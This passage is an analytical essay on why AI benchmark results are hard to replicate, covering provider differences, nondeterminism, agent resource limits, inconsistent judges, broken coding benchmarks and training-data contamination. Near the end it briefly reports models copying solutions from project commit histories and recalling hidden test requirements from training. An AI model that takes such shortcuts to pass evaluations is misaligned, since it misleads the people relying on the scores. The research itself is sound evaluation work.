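| Access and cost | Nothing | The price and the conditions of access | Permission, credits or a lower price |

### Models that disappear or change

Angermeir and colleagues list retired models as an obstacle in five of the 18 packages they tried. One study relied mostly on OpenAI's code-davinci-002, so the team could rerun only a comparison that included a later model. Retirement was the only obstacle they found that was specific to commercial models. Authors could have prevented most of the others, such as missing scripts.

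Authors can also make a model harder to identify by giving only its general name. Ten of the 18 packages did not specify the dated version of the model. In one of these studies, GPT-4 had correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. When Angermeir and colleagues ran the test 15 times with the June 2023 version, most results were between 46% and 55%. The original team may have used a different version, which a dated name in the package would have made possible to check, but Angermeir and colleagues also had to rebuild the software that runs the translated programs. Either could explain the gap.

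There is less evidence that developers often change a model without changing its name. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". For fourteen models, the most common answers matched those from weeks or months earlier on 89% of questions, compared with 84% between two halves of a single day's answers. This shows no sign of change, but the check is coarse and could easily miss a small loss of mathematical skill.

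A dated model name does not guarantee identical behaviour. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) cite Anthropic's warning that changes to the serving system can cause minor differences in behaviour even though the weights behind a given name stay the same. They propose reporting one of three levels of identity for every evaluation: a model name only, a version fixed by the provider, or self-hosted weights with the software and hardware specified. They also recommend logging the model name returned with each reply, since an undated name can later point to a new version.

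### The same model from different hosts

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same ones. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, the AI research organisation Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions. Every model's score differed between providers.

Many of the causes were mundane. Some providers rejected requests because they received too many, some returned empty or incomplete answers, and some set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. In one case, the instruction on how hard to reason never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, which made the differences larger than they would be for an evaluator who resolved the errors first. Providers also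 had more trouble with a newer model than with established ones, which is a problem because evaluators want to test new models quickly.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points, though one passage gives it as 12.5. The paper attributes the gap mainly to faster versions of the model that use less precise numbers.

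The interface a program uses to connect to a model can also change the score. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through MiniMax's own interface than through a widely used standard one. A package should therefore name the interface as well as the provider.

Occasionally a provider serves a different model from the one it claims. Parikh checked 96 services for 13 open models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to other providers. Ninety-two appeared to offer the model they claimed. One offered Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and the other three were less clear. A stricter comparison found that 22 of the 96, including these four, differed noticeably from other services claiming the same model. Reasoning was one source of such differences. Most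 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash had the model reason before answering, but three did not.

Hidden instructions may also change the score. Parikh asked several models for the date and compared the number of input tokens billed, which was 12 for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7. Either the developer or OpenRouter had evidently added a long prompt, but Parikh could not tell which. A replicator who copied the published prompt exactly would still be missing most of the text the model received.

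Authors can reduce these problems by naming one provider and turning off automatic switching to others. They could also save their model's answers to Parikh's questions so that a replicator can check for an obvious substitution. Parikh's audit of all the services cost $7.20. The developer's own service is often the best reference for an open model, but Epoch AI notes that it may offer weaker data security, which matters if test items are secret.

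### Randomness that settings do not remove

The same prompt often gives different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the model always chooses the most likely next token. This happens because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order can depend on the type of graphics processor or on how many requests the computer handles together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

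*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how accuracy varied across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and number of simultaneous requests. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three of the test's 30 questions. With a more precise 32-bit format, the variation almost vanished. Someone who hosts a model can therefore nearly eliminate this source of noise if they accept slower runs and higher memory use. A customer of an online service usually can't choose the number format.

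Agents have more opportunities to diverge because each step depends on the ones before it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

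Setting the temperature to zero to get a steadier score did not stop scores from varying between runs, and it sometimes changed the agent's average performance. The model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero with the same scaffold.

Many of these runs had a standard deviation of around 1.5 points. The difference between one original run and one rerun then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 3-point gap is unremarkable. If the original and the rerun are each averaged over five runs, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.9 points, and a 3-point gap would deserve investigation. The models in this study solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks. Scores have less room to vary when a model solves nearly everything, so the spread may be smaller for the best current agents on an easy benchmark.

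A package therefore cannot promise an exact score for most agent tests, only a range of scores from several runs.

### The computer the agent works on

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment the company began after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommended an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but stopped any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The leaderboard's system allowed short bursts above that amount.

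Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the overall score rose by 6 percentage points. Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the change in score was within the range of chance. Beyond that, the agent could use methods that were impossible under tighter limits. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of standard tools, which used up all the memory under tight limits. Other models wrote the necessary mathematics themselves and needed far less memory.

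So the limits partly determine which skill the test measures. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Its size probably depends on how demanding the tasks are.

A package can specify these limits quite easily, but it needs to give both the amount of each resource that the system guarantees and the level at which it stops the container. Anthropic recommends choosing these two numbers so that scores at one level differ from scores at the other by no more than chance. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate version 4.0 of its benchmark and now allows agents eight hours per task, so that the leading models rarely run out of time.

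The speed of an online model is harder to control. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the service slows down when it is busy, though it has not measured the effect. A developer can reserve computers for its own tests, but outside evaluators usually can't. Their best option is to spread runs over several days and record how long the model took to reply.

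Grading seems much less sensitive to computing power than the agent's work is. In the reruns by Ding and colleagues, cutting the processors used for grading from four to a quarter of one changed the majority verdict on only two of 1,929 evaluations. Replicators on a tight budget can probably reduce computing power for grading first.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

All these problems can also affect the marking when a model marks the answers. Zhu and Zhang sent a judging model 100 requests to rank ten candidates, and repeated the same requests the next day. Only 78 of the rankings matched the first day's, although all the information the provider returned about the model was unchanged.

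In a follow-up, rankings from the same day agreed 80.5% of the time and rankings from different days agreed 80.0% of the time, so the delay did not explain the disagreement. Four providers had typical agreement rates between 74% and 88%. Some of them return a "fingerprint" that is meant to identify the serving set-up, but it did not predict whether the judge would give the same ranking again.

Requiring an identical ranking of ten candidates is a strict test, especially since many of them were nearly tied. In the follow-up, the judge chose the same winner about 95% of the time and put a given pair in the same order 98.6% of the time. An evaluation that needs only a winner, or an average over many answers, would vary much less between runs. Zhu and Zhang also estimated by simulation that two combined rankings, each based on five separate rankings, would match about 98% of the time, at five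 times the cost.

They hosted an open-weight judge with software designed to keep the arithmetic the same regardless of how many requests arrive together. Agreement rose to 98.7% on an otherwise idle server but fell to 89.3% when the server was handling eight other streams of requests. Even a package that specifies the judge's exact weights and software should include instructions to keep other requests off the server and to check that the judge gives the same results on repeated runs.

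If an online judge disappears, the replicator has to use another. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested a rule that two judges must agree before evaluators conclude which of two systems is better. One judge, Luna, often disagreed with human voters. Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but it also left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion. Seven of the other eight conclusions were right. The authors add that agreement alone cannot show whether the judges are good, so a replicator still has to check a replacement judge against human marks.

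### Websites and downloads

A container keeps only its own contents the same from run to run. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with finished containers for all 89 tasks, but many tasks still used the internet. According to the release notes for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026), nine tasks had problems because something outside the container had changed. The new version corrected 28 tasks in all, including some with too few resources or misleading instructions, and one agent's score rose by 12.1%.

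Cutting off the internet prevents this kind of drift and stops agents from looking up solutions, but it can cause correct work to fail. Ding and colleagues tested an offline setting for SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. The setting changed the configuration for 59 patches that the benchmark had already accepted, and all 59 still passed. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could be nearly 5%.

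The researchers got a worse result from containers that held only the libraries needed by the reference solution. Six of 15 accepted patches failed because they used other versions of those libraries, and all six passed once the researchers added the missing versions. The researchers had picked tasks where they expected trouble, so this result doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But the reference solution passed on all of these tasks, so anyone building an offline package should also test it with correct solutions that work differently.

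Tests that let a model search the web are the hardest to preserve. Authors can save the pages their own agent visited, which helps a replicator understand its answers, but another agent will run different searches. Epoch AI notes that the list of blocked sites must also be constantly updated, because copies of the questions can appear on any site. Since the web will have changed, repeating such a test a year later is better understood as running a new test.

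Authors sometimes have to change a package to keep it working. Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers to show how a change affects old results. If the first number changes, agents must do the tasks again. If the second changes, evaluators can regrade the agents' earlier work, provided they saved it. If the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

### Access and cost

Restricting access to a model, as with Anthropic's Mythos, affects a replicator in much the same way as retiring it. The authors can state who may use the model, but only the developer can give other people access.

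Price can exclude people too, though less so for simple tests. Angermeir and colleagues set a limit of $500 per study. Four of the five studies they reran cost only about $30 to $40 for 30 repetitions. The fifth cost about $30 per repetition, so they tested only part of it and stopped after 15 repetitions.

Agent tests can use far more text. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard entry and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. At an illustrative average price of $1 per million tokens, these runs would cost $21,600 and $6,500.

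Regrading saved work is much cheaper. Ding and colleagues' 11,574 test runs took about 69 hours of container time, or roughly 21 seconds each, and incurred no model charges. A replicator with very little money can therefore check the scoring if the package includes the agents' outputs.

To make a full replication possible, the developer could offer free credits or temporary access to the original configuration, much as OpenAI gave SecureBio an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer could also run the replicator's package and return the full logs. This would work for a retired model if the developer had kept the weights, but the replicator would have to trust the developer to run the test as requested.

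## Can a shared package spread errors or spoil the test?

Complete, public packages have two drawbacks. Replicators who reuse the original materials also reuse any mistakes in them, and AI models may learn the answers to published test items during training. Software engineers were debating the first problem well before the second became a concern.

### Inherited mistakes

In 2008, a software engineering journal published opposing views on replication by Barbara Kitchenham and by Shull and colleagues. According to *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research*, Kitchenham warned that lab packages let other teams repeat the flaws in an experiment's design and can be expensive in the long run. She also thought exact replications had limited value because researchers cannot use them in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

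Suppose an experiment on finding faults uses a program whose faults are easy to spot by reading the code. Code reading will do well in the original study and in every replication that uses the same program. Ten matching results would look like strong evidence that code reading works well in general, but they might only show that it works well on that program.

Kitchenham and James Miller, who had made a similar case in 2005, therefore advised replicators to use their own procedures and materials. Gómez, Juristo and Vegas write in *Understanding replication of experiments in software engineering* that supporters of this view worry about four kinds of mistake. The original researchers may overlook a weakness in their design, assign the best participants to their preferred technique, analyse the data wrongly, or unconsciously favour one technique.

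Gómez and colleagues reply that a replicator can expose the first two mistakes by changing the design, and the third by changing the analysis, while keeping everything else the same. Only the fourth requires different researchers. They add that even an independent team might make the same mistake.

They object to changing everything at once mainly because nobody could then explain a different result. They cite research on flatworm memory, in which other scientists failed to confirm the original findings. After several hundred experiments over more than ten years, one of the original researchers had identified about 70 conditions that affected the worms' behaviour. The example is less reassuring than they intend, because a researcher with 70 conditions to choose from can explain away almost any failed replication.

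Gómez and colleagues recommend starting with close repetitions, to learn how much the results vary by chance. Replicators should then change the procedure and materials, then the participants and how they apply the techniques, and finally run a study that keeps only the hypothesis. This sequence would eventually reveal most inherited mistakes, but it takes many replications. Software engineering experiments rarely get that many, so a series will often stop before anyone changes the materials.

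Shull and colleagues valued lab packages as a cheap way to find sources of variation, and considered fully independent replications too expensive to be the norm. Close repetition also has statistical advantages. Juristo and Gómez (2012) note in *Replication of Software Engineering Experiments* that experiments in the field averaged only 55 observations, too few to measure most effects precisely. Identical repetitions can increase the sample. They also make false alarms less likely. If chance alone produces a positive result once in 20 experiments, it will produce two in a row only once in 400 attempts.

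But repeating a small experiment once may add very little. Shepperd (2018), in *Replication studies considered harmful*, used simulations to work out how far a replication's result could differ from the original and still count as confirming it. The range was so wide that almost all replications would confirm the original. Shepperd called replicating such experiments a waste of resources, particularly if they are small or poorly reported, and recommended combining all the relevant experiments in a meta-analysis.

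Combining studies reduces chance error, the problem that worried Shepperd and that Juristo and Gómez hoped to solve, but it does not correct a mistake that all the studies share.

### More runs or more packages?

A simple calculation can separate these two kinds of error. Suppose a benchmark score differs from a model's true ability for two reasons. A fault in the package shifts every run by the same unknown amount, which has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of *s* points. Chance also shifts each run independently, with a standard deviation of *t* points. The average of *k* runs then has a standard deviation of

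√(*s*² + *t*² / *k*)

If *s* is 4 and *t* is 3, one run has a standard deviation of 5.0 points. Nine runs reduce it only to 4.1, and no number of runs can bring it below 4.

The replicators would see no sign of this in their results. Their nine scores would vary by about 3 points, so they would calculate a standard error of 3/√9, or 1 point, although the true uncertainty would be about four times as large.

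Independently built packages help much more, because their faults partly cancel out. With *m* packages and *k* runs of each, the standard deviation is √(*s*² / *m* + *t*² / (*mk*)). The same nine runs could therefore give very different results:

| Number of packages | Runs of each | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.1 points |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 points |
| 9 | 1 | 1.7 points |

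Even two packages with one run each (3.5 points) do better than nine runs of one package. But a new package costs far more than another run, so this doesn't refute Shull and colleagues. It suggests that a replicator should rerun a test a few times to find out how noisy it is, then spend any remaining money on a different test of the same ability.

The shared error also matters less for some questions than for others. If replicators only want to know whether a developer reported its score correctly, a fault in the test items affects the reported and replicated scores equally, so it cancels out. It may also cancel out when they compare two models, but only if it affects both to the same extent. A fault that rewards guessing, for instance, will favour the model that guesses more.

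The calculation for several packages assumes that their faults are unrelated. Two teams that build their tests the same way may well make the same mistakes.

### Two faulty coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are good examples of this. In both, an AI agent gets a description of a problem or a new feature from a real software project and has to change the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. The project's own developers wrote most of these tests to check one particular change.

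OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500, but many faulty tasks remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults.

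In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the agent could not have known. One set of tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. One task described a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

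OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, did. Rerunning the benchmark could not have revealed these faults. Bjarnason and colleagues' 120 runs of SWE-bench Verified, for example, were a good way to measure chance variation, but they all used the same tests.

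OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. A day later, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from that benchmark. The audit drew on analysis by Claude. The most common problem was overly lenient tests. In one task, the agent had to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplied an email address.

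Another task inherited a mistake from the original project, where the "is not one of" operator wrongly did the same thing as "is one of" and the tests expected the wrong answer. The project's developers later corrected this, but the benchmark used a copy of the earlier tests, so an agent that wrote the operator correctly would fail.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their judgements put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.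 The true share could be higher, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get the same scrutiny.

The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 70% are sound, so at least 10 points of the best score must have come from broken ones. Some incomplete solutions may have passed because the tests were lenient, and the model may sometimes have guessed a hidden requirement or remembered it from training. A faulty package can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and the direction of the error may change as models improve.

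Having two benchmarks gave less protection than the calculation implies, because both used the same kind of source. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. These will have faults too, but probably different ones.

The audits also show an advantage of public packages. The LessWrong post was based on descriptions and tests that anyone could inspect without permission, and it reported the problems months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A secret benchmark with the same faults might have stayed in use for much longer. Kitchenham's argument is therefore a good reason to check shared materials before reusing them, but a weaker reason to keep them private.

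Per-item results make the damage easier to repair. Once an audit identifies the broken tasks, anyone with the saved results can recalculate the old scores without those tasks, or with a corrected scorer if only the scorer was at fault.

### Answers in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated if a model has seen its questions or answers during training. Contamination produces another error that reruns cannot detect. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of 200 tasks without having seen the solutions, but has memorised the solutions to 40 of them. It will solve those 40 and about 96 of the other 160, for a score of about 68%. A replicator who tests the same model will get about 68% too.

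Contamination also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. A newer model has usually had more opportunities to see the answers, so part of its apparent improvement may come from memorized answers.

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it also looked for contamination in three models: Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and its own GPT-5.2-Chat. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the tests and the original programmer's solution, and had up to 15 turns to draw details of the task from the model being tested. All three models reproduced parts of some solutions or descriptions. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini gave details of both the description and the solution when it had received only a task's identification number.

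Because GPT-5 had the answers, it could have revealed them in its questions. OpenAI used a second judging model to check for this in the cases of strong contamination. The study is good evidence that the models had memorised some tasks, but weaker evidence about the effect on their scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but does not give the size of the difference.

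Contamination and faulty tests can make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible because of problems with their tests. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the correct guess that the setting was introduced around version 4.1 of the software. An agent that knew only the description would probably have failed, so the task partly tested memory.

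However, keeping the benchmark secret would not have fully prevented this. The tasks came from popular open-source projects whose code, discussions and release notes were already online. A model could have learned about `edit_only` from the release notes without seeing SWE-bench. Publishing a package does more harm when it contains new questions whose answers appear nowhere else.

Sometimes the package itself contains the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. Harbor keeps the tests out of the agent's container, but a self-contained package also has to leave out any project history that contains the solution.

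### Releasing part of a package

The simplest remedies add almost no work for a replicator. OpenAI recommends protecting published datasets with a password, which makes them harder for web scrapers to read. It also recommends canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let developers find test material and remove it from their training data. A canary string works only if developers filter for it, and one user who posts an unprotected copy can undo the benefit of the password. Saved outputs need the same protection, since they often repeat the question and may contain the answer.

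Stronger remedies withhold some or all of the test:

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | What it costs the replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | A description, scores and perhaps some sample items | They cannot rerun the test or look for faulty items |
| Gated access | The whole package, after approval | They have to apply, may be refused, and may not be free to publish everything they find |
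| Delayed release | The whole package, after a fixed period | They cannot check the score when it first matters, and the model may have gone by the time they can |
| Public shell with sealed items | The code, prompts, scorer and sample items | They depend on the owner to run the real items |

A private test set gives the best protection against contamination but requires the most trust. OpenAI gives its own GDPval benchmark as an example of private authorship. Experts in various fields wrote the tasks, and trained reviewers grade the solutions. OpenAI admits that this takes a lot of resources, so building an independent version would be expensive for a second team too.

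Private test questions may not stay private once someone uses them. To test a model that is available only through its developer's online service, an evaluator has to send the questions to that developer. The evaluator therefore needs the developer to agree not to keep the questions or train on them, but has few ways to check that the developer complies.

A compromise is to divide the items at random, publish half and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then inspect and run a representative part of the test. If a new model does much better on the public half, contamination is a likely reason. But this check needs a large test. With 100 items in each half and a score of about 60%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so even a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 500 items in each half, the standard error is about 3 points.

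Delayed release suits a test that its authors expect to replace soon. If they publish the old items when they introduce new ones, replicators can check them for faults and rescore the saved answers. They can also rerun the old items on any model that finished training before the release and is still available. The items would be less useful for newer models, which may have been trained on them.

With a public shell, an outsider can run the sample items to check that the software works, then ask the owner to run the sealed ones and return the scores. The owner could also publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed files on the day of the original test. This short code is computed from the files' contents and would change if even one character did. An auditor who later gets access to the files can use the hash to confirm that the owner has not altered them, but not to judge whether the questions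 were good.

Some safety tests contain hazardous material that delaying release may not make safe to share. A question about evading DNA screening would still be dangerous a year later if the method still worked. The saved outputs may also be more dangerous than the questions, because a model that failed the test may have given usable instructions. The public version of such a package could contain harmless sample items, and approved evaluators could access the rest on the owner's computers.

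Most replicators could then check that the harness runs and that the scorer handles harmless answers correctly, but they would have to rely on the approved evaluators to check whether it recognises dangerous ones. Those evaluators should include at least one team that did not help design the test, since the original team may miss the same faults it missed when writing the scoring rules.
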